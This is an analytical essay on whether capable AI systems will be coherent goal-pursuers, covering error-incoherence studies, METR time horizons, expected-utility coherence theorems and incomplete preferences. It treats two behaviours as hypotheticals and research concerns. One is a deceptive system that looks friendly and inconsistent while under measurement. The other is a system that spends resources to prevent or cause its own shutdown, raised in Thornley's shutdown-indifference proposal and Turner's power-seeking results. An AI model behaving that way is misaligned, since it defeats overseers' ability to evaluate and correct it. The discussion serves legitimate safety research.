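Critics also question the finding about reasoning length. Some think it is trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are naturally scattered. But a model can also pick the same tempting wrong answer to a hard question every time, which would raise bias, so nobody could have been certain that variance would grow faster. Another critic accepts the correlation but thinks it may come from the questions. Short arguments may make only one answer plausible, while longer ones can lead to several, so longer runs would scatter more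 even if the model reasoned equally well throughout. Comparing runs on the same question controls for difficulty but doesn't rule out this explanation.

### Does inconsistent failure count against hidden goals?

Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues expect failures of future AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

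A commenter on RobertM's post gives a good argument for taking the evidence seriously. Suppose training produced a system that was excellent at planning but had the wrong objective. It would pursue that objective competently, so it would usually fail in the same way, like the maze agent that heads for red things when its developer wanted it to find doors. If capable systems fail inconsistently instead, that is some evidence that training hasn't produced such a system. The commenter calls this evidence extremely weak but thinks it is clear which conclusion it favors.

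RobertM replies that a deceptive system could look friendly and inconsistent while anyone was measuring it. He also denies that the synthetic task is evidence about misaligned goals. The smaller networks missed the bottom of the bowl because they lacked the ability to reach it, and bias of that kind is different from a tendency to aim for something else. This seems right. The experiment shows that networks can gain a good idea of their target before they reach it reliably, but only when their training data consists entirely of attempts to reach it. Developers can't be sure that a language model's training is like that.

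Hägele and colleagues accept part of this. They say that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias towards it could come to dominate as models improve, so they recommend more work on badly chosen training objectives. They don't think their own tasks had this problem.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. They describe language models as dynamical systems, meaning systems whose state changes step by step according to a rule, and point out that hardly any possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. RobertM answers, in a reply written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, that hardly any dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, and that language models do so because developers trained them to. One of the researchers agrees, and says the point is that almost every useful property takes work. But AI companies are working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems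 over long periods. The researcher answers that the companies are trying to reduce errors overall, not to change how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance.

### What the researchers changed

In the researchers' first reply to RobertM, one of them conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher listed two other kinds of coherence the team hadn't studied, which were how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single run resemble each other. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. A later reply included an apology for the blog post, which the team had put together much more hastily than the paper.

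Hägele and colleagues then revised both. They now mostly write "error incoherence" instead of "incoherence", and they changed a heading from "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". They now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, rather than "evidence". They also dropped the claim that the work "shifts alignment priorities" and added a paragraph explaining that their method needs a well-defined right answer, so it can't reveal much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

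They didn't withdraw the main conclusions. In the later reply, they maintained that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings where they had compared them. But one of those settings was the 2023 survey, which recorded what people believed and did not measure any model. The summary at the top of the revised post still contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment", although most of the consistent errors in these experiments were ordinary wrong answers.

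Despite the criticism, the finding about length still holds as a description of how those models behaved. The finding about size supports only the modest claim that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its remaining errors more consistent.

### Models that finish longer tasks

Another commenter on RobertM's post found the premise ridiculous, because AI companies are competing to build models that stay coherent over longer and longer tasks, and the research organisation METR measures their progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

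| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because its current tasks can't test models properly at that length. The last row therefore shows only that the model reached the limit of the test. Even so, the increase since GPT-4 is far too large for these corrections to explain.

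Models probably could not have made this progress while becoming more self-undermining in their work. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance at each step of making a mistake from which it never recovers. It will get through 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete much longer tasks, a model must make mistakes less often or get better at noticing and repairing them. Hägele and colleagues themselves say that variance usually builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. METR's results suggest that newer models correct much more of it.

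These results are still compatible with high error-incoherence. At its 50 per cent horizon, a model might complete half of the tasks on every attempt and the other half never, giving an error-incoherence of 0. Or it might complete every task on half of its attempts, giving an error-incoherence of 0.5. METR's horizon would be the same in both cases, because it depends on how often a model succeeds, not on whether its failures repeat.

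The evidence covers three different senses of coherence. METR measures whether a model can stay on a task, and Hägele and colleagues measure whether it gets the same result on repeated runs. Respondents to Sohl-Dickstein's survey judged something closer to whether an entity's parts and projects work towards one end, mixed with how simple that end is. None of this tests preference coherence, which requires experiments in which a system chooses between options.

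METR's results are strongest as evidence against the broad version of the hot mess theory, which says that smarter systems become worse at pursuing any goal consistently. They are weaker evidence that models have goals of their own, since METR sets the goal of each task and a model could work on one for 12 hours without caring about anything once it was finished. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed that if intelligence and coherence started to rise together, this would be a warning sign that his theory was failing, and we should worry more about systems that single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal. The two have been rising together for several years, at least if coherence means staying on a task.

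## What coherence theorems do and do not prove about goals

METR's time horizons and the measurements of error-incoherence don't show whether a system's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Writers who expect capable systems to be coherent in this sense have often relied on theorems. They argue that a system that doesn't behave like an expected utility maximiser must be following a dominated strategy somewhere, and that a capable system won't do that.

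Grace was answering an objection Shah made in 2018, that every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function, so describing a system as an expected utility maximiser gives almost no information about it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem supports the argument's starting point. The theorems people cite assume that preferences are complete rather than proving that they are.

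### Every policy maximises something

Shah's construction uses histories. A history is the full record of what a system has observed and done. For any policy π, define

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π produces a history that scores 1 whatever happens around it, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, because 1 is the highest possible score. The system therefore maximises expected utility, and the proof doesn't use any facts about π.

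Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, because a random number generator controls its motors. If we count the generator's output as something the robot observes, its policy is to make whatever movement corresponds to the latest number. Every history it produces scores 1, even one that ends with the robot shaking itself off the table and breaking. Nobody can exploit the robot either, since it ignores every trade.

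The score has to be all-or-nothing. Shah originally gave one point for each prescribed action, but a researcher who had used the construction in an earlier paper pointed out that this can fail. Suppose a robot that is meant to twitch at every step will fall and break if it twitches at step 9, but will otherwise run for 100 steps. If it always twitches, it earns 9 points. If it keeps still only at step 9, it loses a point there but earns 99 in total, so always twitching doesn't maximise its points. Under the all-or-nothing rule, keeping still even once reduces the score of the whole history to 0.

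The same example distinguishes a robot that twitches from one that wants to twitch as much as possible. The second would keep still at step 9, and it might guard its battery and try to control its power supply. Both maximise a utility function, but only the second has what we would ordinarily call a goal.

Shah thinks the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is best understood as a result about short descriptions. With ten outcomes, a complete list of an agent's choices between pairs has 45 entries, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. If lotteries are allowed, there are infinitely many possible choices, but ten numbers are still enough if the axioms hold. The theorem guarantees that these numbers exist but doesn't restrict what they are.

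He also considers a world without chance, in which an AI system can predict everything. Most of the axioms concern probabilities, so in that world they require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. Hardly anyone would conclude from such a ranking alone that a system will try to take over the world. But a system that wanted power would be just as dangerous there, so the danger must come from what the system ranks highly.

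### Ruling out the trivial utility functions

One repair is to count only utility functions over outcomes, meaning states of the world that contain no record of the actions that led to them. Gustafsson's job candidate then can't defend his circular swaps by saying that he likes histories with a lot of swapping, because the outcome is that he has the same contract and less money. But the repair still allows a function that gives every state the same score, and any behaviour maximises that function, including the robot's. We also have to require that the system prefers some outcomes to others. The repair also excludes some reasonable preferences. Many chess players care whether the winner cheated, for example, but the final position doesn't show that.

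Gustafsson instead treats two outcomes as the same if and only if it would be irrational to care about the difference. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular unless staying at home to avoid mountaineering counts as a different outcome from staying at home to avoid Rome. Gustafsson allows that distinction because only the first is cowardly. He doesn't allow an agent to treat a contract as a different outcome merely because it could have been cheaper. This is a sensible rule for judging people, but it relies on a prior judgment about what it is rational to care about. The theorems don't supply that judgment, and an AI system may not conform to it.

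Training might supply the restriction to outcomes. In a recent exchange about Shah's essay, one commenter argued that reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, would eliminate a preference for trading in circles, because it scores a system on results and circular trading wastes effort. Another commenter accepted this but noted that it adds the premise that the system cares about outcomes. That premise has to be established before anyone can infer what a competent system of that kind will do. Shah does not object to such arguments, as long as nobody claims that the extra premise follows from the theorem.

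Ronny Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour works by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. One program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every movement, and pick the one that scores best on Shah's function. The second program is longer and no more accurate, so by this definition the robot isn't goal-directed. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include a translator for another.

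Fernandez also offers a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to an observer if treating it as a maximiser is their best way of predicting it. Shah objects that some of his relatives have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they have no need to worry that it will take over the world. Fernandez replies that a mouse is goal-directed too, and that a system's danger depends on how powerful an optimiser it is. The laptop is a problem only for the looser version, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop doesn't depend on what Shah's relatives know. But the length of that program does depend on the system's behaviour, which someone has to observe, and no coherence theorem involves the length of descriptions.

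Physics excludes the most arbitrary policies, since, like Block's conversation machine, they would need a lookup table too large to build. The remaining policies have some regularity, but that regularity doesn't have to be a goal, since the twitching robot is also very easy to build.

Requiring a utility function to fit what the system would do in other circumstances doesn't, on its own, exclude Shah's function. That function is built from the entire policy, so it already fits every circumstance, including ones that never arise. But it can't predict behaviour, any more than the belief and desire that Dennett made up for his lectern can. The useful requirement is therefore that an observer choose the utility function from part of a system's behaviour and then use it to predict the rest. If the predictions succeed, the observer has discovered something about the system.

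Some theorems do have conclusions about seeking power, but they also need extra premises. Alex Turner considered reward functions whose values for each state are drawn at random from one distribution. He proved that for most of them, an agent that cares enough about the distant future tends to move towards states from which it can reach more final states. Rewards that make twitching optimal are atypical. To apply the result to a trained system, we would need to know that training produces rewards that are typical in this sense, and developers don't choose rewards at random.

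### The axiom the theorems assume

Thornley's and Shah's objections are compatible because they concern different kinds of utility function. Shah's functions assign numbers to whole histories, so every policy maximises one of them, even the policy of an agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley has in mind functions over the things an agent can gain or lose, such as money and contracts, and a lot of behaviour maximises none of these. To reach a conclusion with real content, a defender of the coherence argument has to prove that an agent will maximise a function of Thornley's kind, since maximising one of Shah's is trivial.

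Thornley went through the results that people had called coherence theorems and found none stating that any agent who can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit an expected utility function | They don't mention losses or dominated strategies |
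| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It mentions neither preferences nor losses |
| Wald's complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

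Wald's theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky thought it mattered most. The umbrella example shows how it works. Each option is a pair of utilities, the first for rain and the second for dry weather. Taking the umbrella is (5, 5) and leaving it at home is (0, 10). If the probability of rain is p, taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 10(1 − p), so taking it is better if p is above one half and worse if p is below.

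Now add an option worth (2, 7). Neither of the other options beats it in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, with an average of (2.5, 7.5). No value of p gives (2, 7) the highest expected utility, because it beats taking the umbrella only if p is below 0.4 and beats leaving the umbrella only if p is above 0.6. By the theorem, an option has the highest expected utility for some set of probabilities, none of them zero, exactly when no other option or random mix of options dominates it.

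The reasoning requires numbers such as 5 and 10. If the walker can't compare being wet with being dry but having to carry an umbrella, there are no numbers to put in the pairs. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent must be able to make such comparisons.

Shah thought Thornley was making too much of this. All theorems have assumptions, he said, and an English summary always leaves some out. To show that coherence theorems exist, he proved a small one about an agent that names a price for switching between any two worlds. Suppose no series of switches can pump money out of the agent. If it would pay to switch from world A to world B and from B to C, then it would have to be paid to switch from C back to A. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, and expected utility theory requires more than that. Shah himself had noted that an agent with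 a price for every switch already has complete preferences.

Shah and Thornley ended up agreeing on the mathematical result that if an agent has complete and transitive preferences, it must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Shah thinks it is harmless to leave out the "if" condition. Thornley disagrees, because the conclusion was supposed to be that advanced systems will satisfy all the axioms, and two of those axioms, completeness and transitivity, are already in the premise.

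### An agent that can't decide

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options but rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap. In both cases the agent prefers neither option, but we can tell them apart by making one option slightly better. An indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, as someone choosing between two identical pots of ten dollars would if we added a dollar to one. An agent with a preferential gap may still prefer neither, as when someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album remains undecided after we add a dollar to the egg.

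Omohundro defends completeness on the grounds that a system may have to choose between any two outcomes, but a system that has to choose can still have gaps in its preferences. An agent that picks the egg on one day and the album on another might be indifferent between them or might have a gap. An observer can tell which by adding the dollar, which changes an indifferent agent's choices but may not change the choices of an agent with a gap. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) suggests that such small changes reveal a problem with choosing rationally only if the agent's preferences are complete.

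Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a dollar taken away, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between A and B, or between A-minus and B. It starts with A:

1. A trader offers B in exchange for A. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers A-minus in exchange for B. The agent doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so it may accept again.

If it accepts both offers, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A, so it has followed a dominated strategy. But its preferences never required it to accept either offer, whereas the job candidate wanted each of his swaps. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to make money. The agent may stop after the first swap, and then the trader has only exchanged an album for an egg.

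Thornley suggests a rule that prevents the loss: never choose an option worse than one you turned down earlier. After giving up A, the agent refuses A-minus and keeps the album.

Thornley shows that such a rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A and then has to choose between C and D. The rule forbids C because C is worse than A, so the agent must take D. This would go against its preferences only if D were worse than C. But then D would also be worse than A, so giving up A could lead only to something worse. The agent would have foreseen this and kept A.

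Part of the argument for transitivity also assumes completeness. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic money pump applies only to circular preferences, although transitivity also rules out some preferences that are not circular. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste might be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference, yet prefer three to one. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming a circle. Gustafsson has an argument against such preferences, but it assumes completeness.

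Dropping completeness has some odd results. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. It can take A now, or it can take C and later have the option to pay a penny for B and another penny for A. It foresees that taking C would leave it with A and two pence poorer, so it chooses A now, even if that costs a penny. Without the later offers, it might have taken C, so it is paying to avoid having more options. Thornley agrees that this seems irrational but notes that the agent never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had.

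Incomplete preferences also raise a problem about lotteries. According to the principle of Negative Dominance, anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible prize in the first to some possible prize in the second. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that this principle conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. The conflict doesn't arise when preferences are complete. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for very different reasons, and asks whether a puzzle about her choices shows that rationality requires complete preferences. The conflict is a real problem for anyone who thinks incomplete preferences are rational. It is less clear why it would harm a machine, since violating Negative Dominance isn't the same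 as losing money.

### Should refused options matter?

Gustafsson rejects Thornley's rule because he thinks a choice should depend only on what an agent can still get, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. When the agent has to choose between the album and A-minus, it can no longer get the egg. Refusing A-minus because the egg used to be available is like finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it. On his view, the agent's mistake was the first swap, when it gave up something better than what it ended up with. A careful agent would refuse that swap because it can't rule out making the second.

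He then constructs a money pump that exploits this caution. The agent has the egg, and a trader makes up to four offers, all of which the agent knows about beforehand:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg and end the offers.
2. If the agent refuses, pay $2 to keep the egg and end the offers.
3. If it refuses again, swap the egg for the album.
4. If it refuses that, swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

We work backwards from the fourth offer, which the agent might accept or refuse because it can't compare the egg with the album minus a dollar. At the third, refusing could leave it with the album minus a dollar and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the album, so a careful agent takes the album. At the second, it is in effect choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again might accept or refuse. At the first, refusing could cost it $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg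 minus $1. So it pays the dollar, even though it could have kept the egg without paying by refusing all four offers.

If Decision-Tree Separability holds, a careful agent can't avoid this pump as it could the two-swap trade. But Thornley's rule defeats the pump. An agent that had turned down the album would refuse the album minus a dollar at the fourth offer, and one that had refused to pay $1 would refuse to pay $2. If the agent refuses the first offer, it will therefore end up with either the egg or the album. It prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, and likes the album no less than the egg minus a dollar, so it has a reason to refuse the first offer.

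*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong post, objects that Gustafsson's principle ignores an agent's ability to remember. Gustafsson told Thornley that an agent that remembers the egg still has no reason to let it affect its choice now. He also said that the rule is a version of resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to a plan, and that his book had already criticised this version. He argued that immunity to money pumps can't by itself be a reason to adopt the rule, because complete preferences would provide the same immunity.

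The last point also weakens the argument from selection. If the rule and complete preferences both prevent losses, pressure to avoid losses doesn't favour complete preferences over the rule.

Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, not what AI systems will be like. He says it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet a money pump, and that his argument isn't meant to show that avoiding circular preferences is useful. But a prediction about AI depends on both that likelihood and that usefulness. Even if he is right that letting refused options influence a choice is irrational, a programmer can easily give a machine a list of the options it has refused, and a machine that used the list would keep its money.

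Philosophers disagree about the requirement as well. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley discusses someone who finds it impossible to compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari, and argues that a person can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over a series of decisions.

### The trader and the rock

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley by trying to complete the theorem himself. He said that if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object. This works against an agent that accepts every trade it doesn't dislike, but not against one that follows Thornley's rule, because that agent objects to the one swap needed to complete the pump.

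Yudkowsky also objected that the example proves too little. He argued that a rock can't follow a dominated strategy either, because it has no preferences, and nobody thinks rocks refute the theorem. He wanted to see a powerful system that steers the future and is incoherent but doesn't follow dominated strategies, along with a description of what it does. Thornley answered that the comparison fails because we can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete.

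Another commenter's suggestion makes Thornley's case more concrete. An agent prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if it contains at least as many of each fruit and more of one. The agent starts with three apples and three bananas and trades them for two apples and five bananas, which it can't compare with what it had. A trader then offers three apples and two bananas. The agent can't compare this offer with its current basket, but refuses because the offer is worse than its first basket. It will still accept any free fruit. Unlike a rock, it pursues fruit, and it wants some trades and refuses others.

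Nobody has shown that this kind of agent can be as capable as Yudkowsky wanted. But the theorems don't show that it can't.

### Committees and the gradual loss of gaps

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* illustrates incomplete preferences with someone who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. No ordinary utility function over toppings describes this person. We can still line up the options so that each comes after any option it is preferred to, and use its position as a score. But pepperoni can come before or after mushroom, so there are several such scores and none is the right one.

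Wentworth compares such a system to a committee whose members each have a utility function and can each veto a trade. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* gives a mathematical version of this idea. Without completeness, a standard set of axioms yields preferences represented by a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, recalls his earlier argument that a market of utility-maximising traders can be impossible to exploit even though the market itself is not a utility maximiser. If he is right, a system can have incomplete preferences and still be quite competent.

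But a committee with vetoes can miss opportunities. Suppose that its two members value the options as follows:

| Option | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 5 |
| Egg and a dollar | 11 | 6 |
| Album | 5 | 10 |

The committee has the egg. A trader offers the album for the egg, and then the egg and a dollar for the album. Both members would be better off after the two swaps, but the first member vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps the egg and doesn't get the dollar. The members would gain the dollar if they could make a binding agreement in advance to do both swaps.

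Wentworth and Lorell conclude in *Why Not Subagents?* that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make such agreements and thereby complete their preferences. An agreement that settled every pair of options would leave no gaps. Thornley replies that they considered only a short-sighted rule, under which a member vetoes any swap that looks bad on its own. A committee that plans ahead can agree to both swaps because it prefers the final result, without deciding whether eggs are better than albums.

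Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley with theorems, arguing that agents with preferential gaps don't have to play strictly dominated strategies. The results apply to decision trees of any size and complexity, not only to the two-swap case.

Another objection is that the avoiding rule gradually removes the gaps it was meant to protect. An agent that has swapped the egg for the album now treats the album as better than the egg minus a dollar, although it had no preference between them before. After enough trades, it may act as though it could compare almost everything. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that Petersen's proposal only makes this process happen all at once at the beginning.

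This is partly right. An agent that picks a plan at the start and keeps to it may behave, for the rest of that run, like one with complete preferences. Another commenter suggested describing such agents as rolling a die to choose a utility function and then following it. But it matters which function the die selects, and that can change each time the agent restarts. An agent that is indifferent between the egg and the album will always take the album once someone adds a dollar to it, while an agent with a gap in its preferences may still take the egg in some runs. An experimenter could tell the two apart by offering the choice in many separate runs.

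A harder case is an agent that doesn't know which trades are coming. One critic argued that if chance decides which offers appear, the agent has to complete its preferences in advance or risk a dominated strategy. Thornley answered that an agent with complete preferences can also be unlucky and can regret a choice it made without knowing what would come next. An agent won't choose an option if it knows a better one is available, and if it doesn't know, it won't notice a loss that could prompt it to change its preferences. Someone outside the agent might notice, such as a developer who trains it on thousands of random series of trades and keeps the version that loses least. Thornley accepts that this situation is different, but says that developers who can shape an agent's preferences could also choose to leave them incomplete.

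Thornley has a practical reason for wanting AI systems to have incomplete preferences. He proposes training them to have no preference between some outcomes in which people shut them down and others in which people don't, so that they won't spend resources on preventing or causing a shutdown. If incomplete preferences always led to losses, a capable system would be likely to get rid of them, and the proposal would be hopeless. Thornley's argument removes that objection, but it doesn't establish whether developers can train such preferences into a system or whether the preferences would last.

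### Which steps are mathematics

Bales sets out the argument as a way of predicting AI behaviour. In a summary of the paper, Harris lists the three claims the argument needs: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. Bales argues that all three are false.

Thornley's agent is a counterexample to the claim that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility, at least for utilities over goods. Shah's construction undermines the claim about prediction, because it applies to every policy. The claim that AI will avoid exploitation depends on practical conditions like those AI Impacts lists, so it isn't a mathematical claim.

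Three parts of the argument do hold mathematically. Preferences that satisfy the four axioms can be represented by an expected utility function. An agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility, for some set of probabilities, to avoid dominated strategies. An agent that has cyclic preferences and will pay for each trade around the cycle can lose money without limit, as long as it keeps accepting the trades. The mathematics therefore supports the step from avoiding self-defeat to preference coherence only for systems that already have complete and transitive preferences, and it doesn't support the step from preference coherence to goal-directedness at all.

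Closing either gap requires facts about particular systems. Applying Wald's theorem requires finding out whether a system has preferences over the relevant goods and whether it can compare all of them. Concluding that the system is goal-directed requires showing that it cares about outcomes, and that a fairly simple account of which outcomes it cares about predicts behaviour that wasn't used to build the account.

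Thornley doesn't think his objection shows that advanced AI will be safe, or that it is unlikely to maximise expected utility. A system with incomplete preferences can still be dangerous. The fruit-collecting agent can't compare some baskets, but it would still rather have all the fruit. A commenter suggested that anyone who simply tried to build the most powerful agent possible would probably get something very close to an expected utility maximiser, and Thornley said this could well be right. He denies only that the theorems show that a powerful agent that starts with gaps in its preferences is likely to close them later.

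## What selection rewards in evolution and in training

Thornley and Yudkowsky disagree about what a capable agent's preferences must be like. Whether evolution or training would produce such preferences is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much inconsistency disadvantages an agent. Selection can remove a flaw that the agent never notices, unlike the self-reform that Omohundro described.

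Suppose a firm runs a thousand slightly different copies of a trading program, and each month it replaces the least profitable copies with new versions of the most profitable. Many of the copies will pay a small fee to swap dollars for euros, euros for yen, and yen for dollars. The firm's method will remove this flaw only under three conditions:

- The copies meet the situation that exposes it. If nobody ever offers all three swaps, the flawed copies earn as much as the others, and the flaw persists like that of Omohundro's bird.
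- The loss is greater than the cost of avoiding it. Checking every trade for circles takes time, and a slower program may miss more profit than the check saves.
- Some copy does better. If all thousand share the flaw and no new version happens to lack it, the firm has nothing to replace them with.

### When an organism counts as one agent

Dennett relied on evolution to justify attributing goals to living things. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha adds a condition that he calls unity of purpose. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, beliefs and desires explain what a person does only if the person's mind has some unity. Likewise, treating an organism as an agent works only if its traits serve one overall goal. That goal is fitness, roughly the organism's success in reproducing. Organisms are the main examples of biological agents because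 they generally meet this condition, while genes and groups do not.

An organism's genes usually all benefit when it has more offspring. A gene in a male mouse normally reaches the next generation only if the mouse has offspring, and each offspring is equally likely to inherit that gene or the matching one on the other chromosome. But some genes disable the sperm that carry the alternative version. Suppose a male would normally have ten offspring, five of them with a given gene. A version of the gene that disables the sperm without it might reduce his offspring to eight but be inherited by seven of them. It will then spread, even though it makes him worse at reproducing. If we describe the male as an agent trying to have offspring, we have to say that he is working against his own goal, and we can't explain this by saying that he has a false belief.

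Conflict of this kind can even make competitive success nontransitive, so that each winner beats the one before it but a later winner loses to an earlier one. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes an experiment on yeast cells infected with a "killer" virus. Selection acted on the viruses within each cell and on the cells within the population. The yeast became fitter over short periods but ended up less fit than its ancestors. If competitive success isn't transitive, we can't assume that the latest winner is the best so far, let alone that its preferences are consistent.

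Biologists also disagree about how literally to take goals in organisms that do have unity of purpose. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of female rats that kill their malformed offspring. Biologists may say that the rats know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them, without meaning that rats actually think this. Gardner (2019) defends this habit as a tool, because people easily solve some logical problems when they are framed in terms of agents with goals, but struggle with the same problems in other forms. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that population geneticists tend to distrust the idea that selection maximises fitness, while biologists in other areas still widely treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise it.

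### Maximising fitness with circular choices

An animal that maximises its fitness may still make choices that look intransitive, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed this in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) for an animal that maximises its long-run rate of energy gain. In their model, options appear and disappear by chance. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result requires that the options available now are a guide to those available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how the cycle arises.

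A bird can hunt three kinds of prey. Anywhere else, it would gain one unit of energy a minute.

| Prey | Energy | Time to eat | How long it stays while the bird eats something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 minute | leaves at once |
| B | 10 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| C | 7 | 3 minutes | leaves at once |

Compared with feeding elsewhere, eating A gains the bird 2 units, eating B gains 7 and eating C gains 4. It now meets the prey in pairs:

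- A and B: if the bird eats A first, B is still there a minute later, so the bird gets both and gains 9. If it eats B first, A leaves and it gains 7. It takes A.
- B and C: whichever it eats, the other will have gone. It takes B, because 7 is more than 4.
- A and C: again it can have only one. It takes C, because 4 is more than 2.

The bird takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, yet it is still pursuing a single quantity. The circle disappears if we describe each option by everything that follows from it, since "A, then B" isn't the same option as "A". Gustafsson asked which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about. Here the difference is ten units of energy, and a rational agent may clearly care about that. The circle also depends on prey leaving. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* points out that the 2014 model produces circular preferences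 only when options may be unavailable later. If all three kinds of prey were always there, the bird would rank them by energy per minute: B, A, C.

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) had already found another way to get the same result in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, in which an option the animal doesn't choose protects it against a run of bad luck. For example, an animal might risk hunting difficult prey when it can fall back on nearby berries, but not when the alternative is another kind of prey that may also escape.

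A swindler might not be able to make money from the bird. In a swap, the bird loses whatever it gives up, so B would no longer be available after it ate A. A bird that took this into account would rank the prey B, C, A and refuse to trade in a circle. But a bird with a fixed habit of taking A whenever it sees A and B together would lose energy in such swaps, and natural selection would not have corrected the habit if the bird's ancestors had never encountered them. Houston, McNamara and Steer make the general point in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may do well where they evolved but differ in a new environment such as a laboratory, where some may do very badly.

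Animals have made consistent choices in some experiments and inconsistent ones in others. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found that male fruit flies' choices among genetically distinct females formed a transitive ranking, and that these choices helped the males produce more offspring. Flies choose mates often, and poor choices lead to fewer offspring, so one would expect selection to make these choices consistent.

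Studies of the roundworm *C. elegans* have found both consistent and inconsistent choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worms chose food as if maximising utility. This is a harder test than choosing between pairs, because the amounts varied as well as the kinds, and the worms' choices had to fit the rule that more is better. But in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred one chemical to another by about two to one when the third option was a neutral liquid. When the experimenters replaced the liquid with a third chemical, only about a tenth of the worms went to it, but the rest now preferred the second chemical to the first by about two to one. The experimenters traced such effects to individual sensory neurons. Perhaps the reversal does very little harm to a worm in the soil, or perhaps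 avoiding it would take more neurons than the benefit justifies.

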